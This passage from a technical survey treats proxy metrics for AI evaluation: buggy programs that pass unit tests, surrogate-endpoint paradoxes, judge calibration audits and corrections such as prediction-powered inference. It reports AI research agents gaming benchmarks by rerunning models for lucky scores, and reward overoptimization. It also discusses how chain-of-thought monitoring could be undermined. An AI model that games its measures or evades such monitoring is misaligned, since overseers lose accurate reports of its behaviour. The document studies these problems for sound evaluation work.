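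The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. To see what kinds of programs received this extra reward, Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% contained real bugs (95% interval 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests, invalid inputs or timeouts. This analysis wasn't preregistered, and the share with real bugs fell from 69% as Zhang refined the rules for excluding these other failures. In two other small models, the share was 45% and 63%.

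A check that took little compute predicted, before training, on which tasks these false positives would be common. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

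The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed flat during training in two of the three models and fell in the third. It also didn't grow in a longer run of 800 steps with two of the models. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that the tests rewarded existing mistakes but didn't teach the models to look for new ones. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong answers disappear when J is positive, but GRPO can't distinguish a buggy program from a correct one if both pass. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so the update reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests.

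The average could hide harm on particular tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks that the check flagged, the first model scored 1.60 points lower after training with the original tests, but five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference. A second model showed the opposite pattern. Zhang treats this result as exploratory and makes no claims about larger models, longer training or longer programs.

The false positives are concentrated on a few tasks, so a lab could remove about half of them by repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training tasks. For some of those tasks, the extra tests are the ones that need repair.

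## Whether a proxy stays valid as the model changes

The fourth premise of the argument from score to property is that the proxy keeps agreeing with the gold standard as the model changes. This is called transport. A lab validates its honesty score on answers from its current model, and training then replaces that model with one that writes differently. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because they often judge a drug by a lab test or a scan when they want to know whether patients live longer.

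### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients, as blood pressure does for strokes. The statistician Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989): testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid way of testing whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives the main condition that follows from this. Leaving out the timing of events, and writing S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, it is

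distribution of Y given S and the treatment = distribution of Y given S

For a surrogate to be valid, treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value must do equally well. In a training run, the policy takes the place of the treatment. For example, among answers with an honesty score of 0.8, those from the trained model must be as honest as those from the original model.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who had them were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether this saved lives. The investigators randomly assigned a drug or a placebo only to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with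 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients taking the drugs and 16 taking a placebo. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of higher mortality, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

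A language model can produce the same paradox. Suppose a model knows the subject of half the questions it gets. On those questions, 80% of its answers are detailed and 90% are right. On the other half, 20% are detailed and 30% are right. Within each half, detailed and short answers are equally accurate. But overall, 78% of detailed answers are right and only 42% of short ones, so a proxy that rewards detail looks informative on a validation sample. If training then makes every answer detailed, the proxy score doubles while accuracy stays at 60%. If the model has to invent the extra details, and this lowers its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects to 10%, overall accuracy falls to 50%.

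Detail and accuracy were correlated because knowing the subject increased both. Training changed the detail without adding any knowledge. Adjusting statistically for the surrogate doesn't solve this problem. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites Judea Pearl's point that conditioning on a surrogate isn't equivalent to controlling it in an experiment.

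*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reviews three routes to the surrogate paradox, which the statistician VanderWeele identified. The first is a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. The second is a treatment that also does harm without acting through the surrogate, as the CAST drugs probably did by provoking fatal arrhythmias. Third, a treatment may improve the surrogate mainly in cases where that does harm. For example, looking facts up makes most answers more accurate, but training might increase lookups only on topics where the available pages are unreliable.

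*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* argues for judging a surrogate across trials, by whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more. For a lab, one training run corresponds to one trial. The 500 expert checks in the honesty example all come from one model, so they are like observations of untreated patients. Another 5,000 checks from the same model wouldn't show what happens when training raises the score. Most labs have too few comparable runs for a trial-level analysis, but they can check the proxy again on each new model.

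### A judge that reverses a ranking

Changes in a judge's error rate can reverse the order of two models. In this example, the judge recognizes correct answers equally well from both models but is fooled more often by B's errors:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 50% |
| Right answers that the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 10% | 40% |
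| Pass rate that the judge reports | 58% | 65% |
| Passed answers that are right | 93% | 69% |

A's pass rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and B's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If B is a later checkpoint of A, the lab sees the pass rate rise by 7 points while accuracy falls by 10. The last row shows that Prentice's condition fails, because a passing answer is more likely to be correct if it comes from A than if it comes from B.

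More validation on A's answers would only measure A's error rates more precisely, and using those rates to correct B's score makes the result worse. The formula from the section on measuring agreement would change B's score from 65% to (0.65 − 0.10)/0.80, or about 69%. The lab needs at least some gold labels for B's answers.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a procedure for using a few such labels to decide whether an existing calibration still works. They stress that transport can fail even when the prompts are identical, because the new policy writes a different kind of response. The procedure has four steps:

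1. **Calibrate.** The lab gets gold labels for a random slice of the original policy's answers and fits a function f that turns a judge score into an expected gold label. The simplest version uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest fit that never falls as the score rises. If equally large groups of answers with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have average labels of 0.50, 0.66 and 0.60, then f gives 0.50 for the first group and 0.63 for the other two. The average of f over the slice stays equal to the average label. A two-stage version also takes response length into account, since judges often favor long answers.
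2. **Score the new policy.** The new policy answers the prompts, the judge scores every answer, and the average of f(S) is the estimate of the policy's gold score.
3. **Audit.** The lab gets gold labels for about 50 to 200 of the new policy's answers, calculates the residual Y − f(S) for each, and tests whether the average residual is zero.
4. **Decide.** If the policy passes, the lab reuses the calibration. If it fails, the lab recalibrates with labels from the new policy or withholds the estimate.

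The audit targets the right quantity because the average residual is exactly the error in the estimate:

average of Y − average of f(S) = average of (Y − f(S))

A calibration fitted to model A in the table would give f = 0.93 for a pass and 0.14 for a fail. Applied to model B, it estimates 66% accuracy, but B's true accuracy is 50%, so the average residual is −0.16. An audit of 100 answers would detect a shift of this size about 94% of the time, and an audit of 50 answers about 70%. Prediction-powered inference can also use the audit labels to correct the estimate.

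Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the gold labels at about 16 times the cost. They calibrated on Llama 3.3 70B and then audited four other policies: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality responses. The first three passed, but the fourth failed with an average residual of −0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale, which means the calibrated judge greatly overrated it. It still ranked last, so they withheld only its absolute score.

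Across all the sample sizes and labeling budgets Landesberg and Narayan tried, calibration with response length ordered 94.4% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 90.9% for raw judge scores. It improved the absolute scores more, reducing their typical error by 69%. With 5,000 prompts and gold labels for 5% of the calibration answers, the procedure ordered 99% of pairs correctly at about one-fourteenth the cost of labeling every answer with GPT-5. The audits cost extra, which they estimate at roughly 10–20% at first.

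Because GPT-5 supplied the gold labels, these results show how well a small AI judge can stand in for a larger one from the same developer. If both overrate the same answers, the residuals stay near zero. The unhelpful policy was also easy to catch, and none of the policies had trained against the judge. A separate test on short Python problems, with unit tests as the gold standard, found a subtler failure. GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs, with an average residual of −0.065.

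The calibration can fail even if the judge stays equally accurate, because f depends on how common good answers are. If model A's accuracy fell from 60% to 30% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the old calibration would estimate 41%. Landesberg and Narayan observed this problem in an experiment on pairs of chat answers. When they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from its natural level of about 51% to 30% or 70%, the estimates were off by −0.14 and +0.14. A correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity had almost no bias under the same changes. But when the shares matched, its typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for calibration.

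### What a zero average residual can miss

A small audit may pass a policy because it has too few labels to detect the shift. With 100 pass-or-fail labels as noisy as model B's, an audit would detect a shift of −0.05 only about 20% of the time, and using fewer labels makes a policy more likely to pass. The confidence interval for the average residual is therefore more informative than the verdict. An interval from −0.09 to 0.09 passes the test, but it includes errors larger than many of the improvements labs report.

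Errors in different kinds of answers can also cancel. If the calibrated score is 0.05 too low for the 80% of answers that are cautious and 0.20 too high for the 20% that are confident, the average residual is zero. If training then raises the share of confident answers to 60%, the average residual becomes 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.10, even though the judge scores each kind of answer exactly as before. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range, and within subgroups where fairness is a concern. Checking by score range would miss the problem in this example if cautious and confident answers had the same scores, so a lab also needs to check residuals by features of the answers that training might change.

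The fitted function is flat beyond the range of the labeled data, so if the highest score in the calibration slice was 0.80, an answer scoring 0.95 gets the same estimate as one scoring 0.80. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of scores outside the range as a warning sign. A policy trained on the score is especially likely to exceed that threshold.

If a proxy passes an audit, that is evidence only about the checkpoint the lab audited. A lab that keeps training the model needs to repeat the audit and, if the proxy fails, decide whether to replace it.

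### Retraining the proxy during training

One option is to collect new gold labels on the policy's current outputs and retrain the proxy on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better response in each pair. A new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from these choices. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty.

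In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round's policy started again from the original model. Most methods improved little after three rounds. All of them still overoptimized to some extent, and in every round the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

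Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this proxy had been trained on four times as many labels as the first one, so part of its advantage probably comes from having more data. But training on only the newest labels also gave much better results than the first round, with the same number of labels. This suggests that labeling the current policy's outputs also helps.

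Averaging the proxies from different rounds, or averaging their weights, did no better than using the latest one. But with larger proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or using the lowest score as the reward came close to the results of training on all the labels.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered as well:

| Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original model | Least overoptimization, and the most reliable results |
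| A blend of the previous round's start and its trained policy | Steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimized runs didn't recover |
| The previous round's trained policy | The gold score fell again in round 2, and its average never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

A better proxy therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after long optimization. A policy whose outputs vary little produces few better answers for the improved proxy to reward. Starting over avoids the problem but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

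These models are tiny by current standards, and the gold standard was a fixed model. With human raters, every round of retraining costs money, and each new proxy would learn the raters' mistakes. Retraining can't correct errors in the gold standard, and neither can gold checks inside the reward.

### Keeping some measures out of training

Once a lab trains on its improved proxy, it again has no independent check on the result. A measure not used in training can serve as that check, because the policy gets no direct reward for scoring well on it.

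Some developers treat a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as a measure of this kind. If the graders see only the answer, training doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. A monitor that reads the reasoning may then find a plan to exploit a test even when the answer hides it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but also reports a worry that changes in training could undermine it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also warns that this kind of monitoring may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Hiding the reasoning from the graders protects it only partially, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and training on one can change the other.

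Keeping a measure out of training also takes careful engineering. OpenAI has said that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it later found that some graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during the training of models it had released. It fixed the affected reward pathways and reported no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

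Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used several layers of held-out measures. They had AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, devise training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test examples. The operating system also blocked their access to a further benchmark, which they didn't know existed. The method that topped the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

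Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for each failure. As they point out, this made it a validation set, so its score for the chosen method was no longer an independent result. Choosing the method with the highest score tends to inflate that score even when nobody cheats. If five equally good methods each get about half of 200 test items right, and their errors are independent, the top scorer will appear about 4 percentage points better than it is, on average.

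They therefore based the final test on Petri, which they hadn't used to choose any of the methods. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the target model for up to five turns. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every combination of failure and conversation length, and this also held for models up to 4.7 times larger. This is much stronger evidence than the benchmark scores the agents were trying to raise, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the audits are still only a proxy for behavior in deployment.

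The agents sometimes exploited noise in the measures they could see. A monitor and a follow-up review identified 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Using several benchmarks seems to have helped, because methods that optimized only one didn't generalize.

Their check for lost abilities was less sensitive. It rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on some capability benchmark fell entirely below the original model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every model passed. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

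In another experiment, Petri itself was the target. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised the Petri alignment score of an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri guided this search, so, unlike the earlier audit results, the 65% isn't independent evidence.

Held-out tests can also miss failures they weren't designed to find. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviors involved, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope.

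## Correcting reported results for proxy error

If an audit finds that a judge scores a new checkpoint six points too high, the lab can subtract six points from its reported result. But the audit only estimates the error, so the corrected result is less certain than one would expect from the number of judged answers. Reducing that uncertainty takes more gold labels, and a judge can replace fewer of these than one would expect from its low price.

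### Undoing the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers as honest. It accepts 90% of the honest answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 70% of the dishonest ones (a specificity of 0.7). As the section on measuring agreement showed, such a judge reports a rate of (1 − specificity) + J · h when the true rate is h, where J is Youden's index, sensitivity + specificity − 1. Solving for h gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

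corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.60, or 83.3%. The raw rate is too low because the judge wrongly rejects 8.3% of all answers and wrongly accepts only 5%. These errors cancel when exactly 75% of the answers are honest, and the raw rate is too high when fewer are.

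The lab has to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a group of answers with both a verdict and a gold label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that accounts for two sources of uncertainty. One is the sample of judged answers, since another sample would have had a slightly different pass rate. The other is the calibration set, since other gold-labeled answers would have given slightly different error rates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

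variance = [p(1 − p)/n_judged + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ honest and m₀ dishonest answers. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000016, 0.000625 and 0.000058. The second term, from the uncertainty in the sensitivity, is about 89% of the total because most answers are honest. Dividing by J² = 0.36 almost triples the total. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 4.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 92%. Without the bias correction and the uncertainty from the calibration set, the interval would run from 79.2% to 80.8%.

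Judging another 90,000 answers would barely narrow the interval, but changing the mix of calibration answers would help. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

In the example, the ratio of dishonest to honest answers is 0.43, or about 60 to 140. This split reduces the margin from 8.6 to 7.7 points without extra labels. The lab needs a small pilot set to estimate the ratio, and a way to find enough answers of each kind.

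Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with the same judge, 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, was close to the intended 95% at every true rate they tried. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value at most true rates. In a test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, coverage was 95% to 99% for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

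The lab could also ignore the judge and estimate the honesty rate directly from its 200 gold labels. If they came from a random sample of answers, the standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 4.4. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction would be more precise than this direct estimate. With unlimited judged answers and equal sensitivity and specificity, the judge's sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

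### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Since the proxy error is e = S − Y, the average gold label equals the average proxy score minus the average error. The lab estimates the first average from the N answers that only the proxy scored, and the second from the n gold-labeled answers:

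estimate = mean of S over N answers − mean of (S − Y) over n answers

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers. The lab also has gold labels for another 200 random answers from the same model, of which 140 are honest and 60 dishonest. The judge passes 130 of the honest ones and 22 of the dishonest ones, so its verdicts match the gold labels on 84% of the 200. The proxy mean is 0.76 and the gold mean is 0.70, so the average error is 0.06. The corrected estimate of the share of honest answers is 0.78 − 0.06 = 0.72.

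Because the two groups of answers are independent, their variances add:

variance = Var(S)/N + Var(e)/n

The judge's error is 1 or −1 on the 16% of answers it gets wrong and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.16 − 0.06² = 0.156. The variance of the PPI estimate is 0.78 · 0.22/10,000 + 0.156/200, or about 0.0008, which gives a standard error of 0.028. With the gold labels alone, the standard error is √(0.70 · 0.30/200) = 0.032. Matching PPI's precision without the judge would take about 263 gold labels, so the 10,000 verdicts improve precision only as much as about 63 extra gold labels would.

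PPI helps here because the error varies less than the gold label itself. With a poor judge, the error can vary more, and PPI is then less precise than using the gold labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = gold mean on n + λ · (proxy mean on N − proxy mean on n)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The variance is smallest at λ = Cov(S, Y)/((1 + n/N) · Var(S)), which is 0.63 in the example. The table compares the methods on the same data.

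| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 78.0% | 0.4 points | Not comparable, since the estimate is biased |
| Gold labels alone | 70.0% | 3.2 points | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 73.6% | 4.2 points | 122 |
| PPI | 72.0% | 2.8 points | 263 |
| PPI++ | 71.3% | 2.6 points | 311 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the gold labels alone because it uses those labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It does not use their direct evidence about the model, which is that 70% of a random sample was honest.

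### Efficiency and coverage

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering holds in general for yes-or-no labels, if the calibration set is a large random sample of the answers under evaluation. PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve without further assumptions. PPI has the next lowest of the three methods, and Rogan-Gladen has the highest.

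The optimal method replaces each verdict with the average gold label of answers that got that verdict. In the example, a pass counts as 130/152 = 0.86 and a fail as 10/48 = 0.21. Landesberg and Narayan apply the same idea when they fit the function f to judge scores. With only two possible verdicts, PPI++ gives the same result in large samples. With a longer rating scale, a single λ can't capture a curved relationship between ratings and gold labels. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of such a case, every corrected method kept its coverage, but estimating the average gold label separately for each rating gave narrower intervals.

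In simulations with yes-or-no labels, the judges had sensitivities and specificities of 0.6 to 0.8, and 1% to 10% of the 2,000 answers had gold labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.2, and Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

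Chen and colleagues also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models on Chatbot Arena. They used human votes for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons per rival, repeated the random split 1,000 times, and aimed for 90% coverage.

| Method | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and the rival | Too narrow to be useful |
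| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

Coverage of 100% means little when the interval contains nearly every possible win rate. Even the PPI++ intervals have no visible benefit over human votes alone. With only 41 to 49 votes per rival, the usual formula for a 90% interval gives a width of about 24 to 26 points without a judge. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, agreed poorly with the voters (J between 0.14 and 0.46).

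These methods assume that every answer is equally likely to get a gold label. Design-based supervised learning, a related method from the social sciences, also works when a lab oversamples some kinds of answers. It applies the weighting described earlier to the proxy errors, dividing each labeled answer's error by the probability of labeling that answer:

estimate = mean of S over all answers − (1/N_all) · sum of e/π over the labeled answers

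Here π is the labeling probability and N_all is the total number of answers. Suppose the lab labels 100 of 1,000 suspicious answers and 100 of the other 9,000, and the average errors in the two groups are 0.30 and 0.03, respectively. The correct adjustment is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.057. A plain average over the 200 labeled answers would give 0.165 and overcorrect the result by nearly 11 points.

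### When error rates change

Both methods can fail if the calibration data come from a different model or an earlier test. PPI assumes that the average error stays the same, so a change in the share of honest answers can bias its estimate. Such a change biased Landesberg and Narayan's calibration. Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has an average error of zero on an old calibration set with 75% honest answers. If only 50% of the new model's answers are honest, PPI with the old labels gives an estimate of 60%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, and note that such shifts can arise because labs collect calibration labels in advance and reuse them.

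Rogan-Gladen's advantage disappears if the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose the judge passes dishonest answers 5 percentage points more often for the new model, and 40% of that model's answers are dishonest. The pass rate is 2 points too high. Because the correction divides by J, the corrected rate is 3.3 points too high when J is 0.6 and 10 points too high when J is 0.2. An audit of the new model can detect such a change, as the previous section described.

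*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can badly distort a comparison of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Math (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
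|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points, and the correction shared by both models increased this gap to 33 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Calibrating Rogan-Gladen separately for each model took twice as many labels and gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right direction but estimated the difference at three times its true size, and its interval excluded the true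 value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the wrong model higher in biology, before and after the shared correction.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals for both. These figures were a clear warning in biology but not in math, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction in math still showed a clear advantage for Qwen over a model that was almost equally accurate, so an interval that includes zero doesn't show that a shared calibration set is safe. PPI++ with separate labels was the most reliable method overall, but Fiedler advises making weaker claims with any method when J is low.

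Some corrections instead target a known bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers. These can remove real information if the feature the judge favors also reflects quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted judge verdicts for length and then tried to identify the best answers. The adjustment helped on LLMBar, where length had little to do with the human verdicts, but hurt on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where length had a correlation of 0.79 with the human scores. On Nectar, the share of the top two answers that the method found fell from 0.58 to 0.52. GPT-4 supplied Nectar's gold rankings and itself favors detail, so that drop may partly reflect a bias that the judge shares with the rankings.

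### Error rates known only within bounds

A lab may know a judge's error rates only roughly. If sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with true rates from 75% to 92%, before accounting for sampling error. The 75% figure assumes a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65, and the 92% figure assumes 0.85 and 0.75.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds to get a single estimate. Its method finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed labels most probable, including the verdicts on answers without gold labels. With few gold labels, an unrestricted search can produce implausible error rates, so the method restricts each rate to a range calculated from the gold labels. If the judge correctly rejected 7 of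 10 wrong answers, the allowed specificity is roughly 51% to 82%, and if it rejected 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 64% to 75%.

These are 75% ranges, so they will sometimes exclude the true error rate and bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for lower variance. Across simulated and real evaluations, the basic method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods that treat all answers alike. A version with separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative. The gains were largest with few gold labels. Adding 10% more labels would give roughly the same benefit as a 9% reduction, so the basic method offers a modest improvement at best.

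### Intervals for single scores

Confidence intervals for an average don't show how far one answer's score might be from its gold label. Conformal prediction provides an interval for each answer. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. The lab calculates the absolute error |S − Y| for each of n gold-labeled answers.
2. It sorts the errors and, for 90% coverage, takes the one in position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up.
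3. It adds this error to each new score and subtracts it to get the ends of the interval.

With 99 gold-labeled answers, the lab uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.25, a new score of 0.60 gets an interval from 0.35 to 0.85.

The method works for any distribution of errors, as long as the new answer and the calibration answers are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new answer's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Answers from a model that has since trained on the score aren't exchangeable with the calibration answers. The guarantee is also an average over all answers, so it may not hold for the highest-scoring ones, which are more likely to have large positive errors.

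*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine conformal methods, most of which can give wider intervals to less certain scores. GPT-4o mini rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the gold standard was the average rating from three people. With one common method, conformalized quantile regression, coverage was 91% to 94%. The intervals averaged 1.15 points wide for consistency with the source text and 2.87 for coherence. The scale spans only 4 points, so an interval of 2.87 points does little to narrow down a single summary's rating.

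The results were worse on four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, half of them used for calibration. There, the same method's intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide, nearly the whole scale. A method with narrower intervals had coverage of only 69% to 79%. Sheng and colleagues suggest using the interval's midpoint as a corrected score, because it tended to be closer to the human rating than the judge's own score.

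### How many gold labels a judge can save

PPI and its variants leave open how much any correction could save with a better formula or far more judged answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit for yes-or-no labels. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, then n gold labels combined with any number of verdicts are worth at most

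n / (1 − r²) gold labels

In the PPI example, r² is 0.36, so the 200 labels can never be worth more than about 314 labels. With PPI++ and 10,000 verdicts they are already worth 311, so a million more verdicts would add almost nothing.

They then prove that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In that case, the judge saves at most half the gold labels, so 500 labels with a judge are worth at most 1,000 without one.

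An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge misjudges 100 of the answers. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Every answer it passes is then correct, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. This gives an r² of 0.44, which makes each gold label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead passes 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, r² is only 0.20 and each label is worth about 1.25. A better judge raises the limit, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make each label worth up to 4.

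High agreement doesn't avoid this limit, because the judge's accuracy matters only relative to the model's. A judge with 95% agreement still can't reduce the labels needed to evaluate a model by more than half if that model is right 95% of the time. Agreement is also a poor measure of bias. At 90% agreement, a raw score can be 10 points too high or too low, so the difference between two models can be wrong by up to 20 points. When a weak model's answers serve as the answer key for a yes-or-no task, the ranking of better models can reverse. If the better models get everything right that the weak model does, each additional correct answer disagrees with the key and lowers their score.

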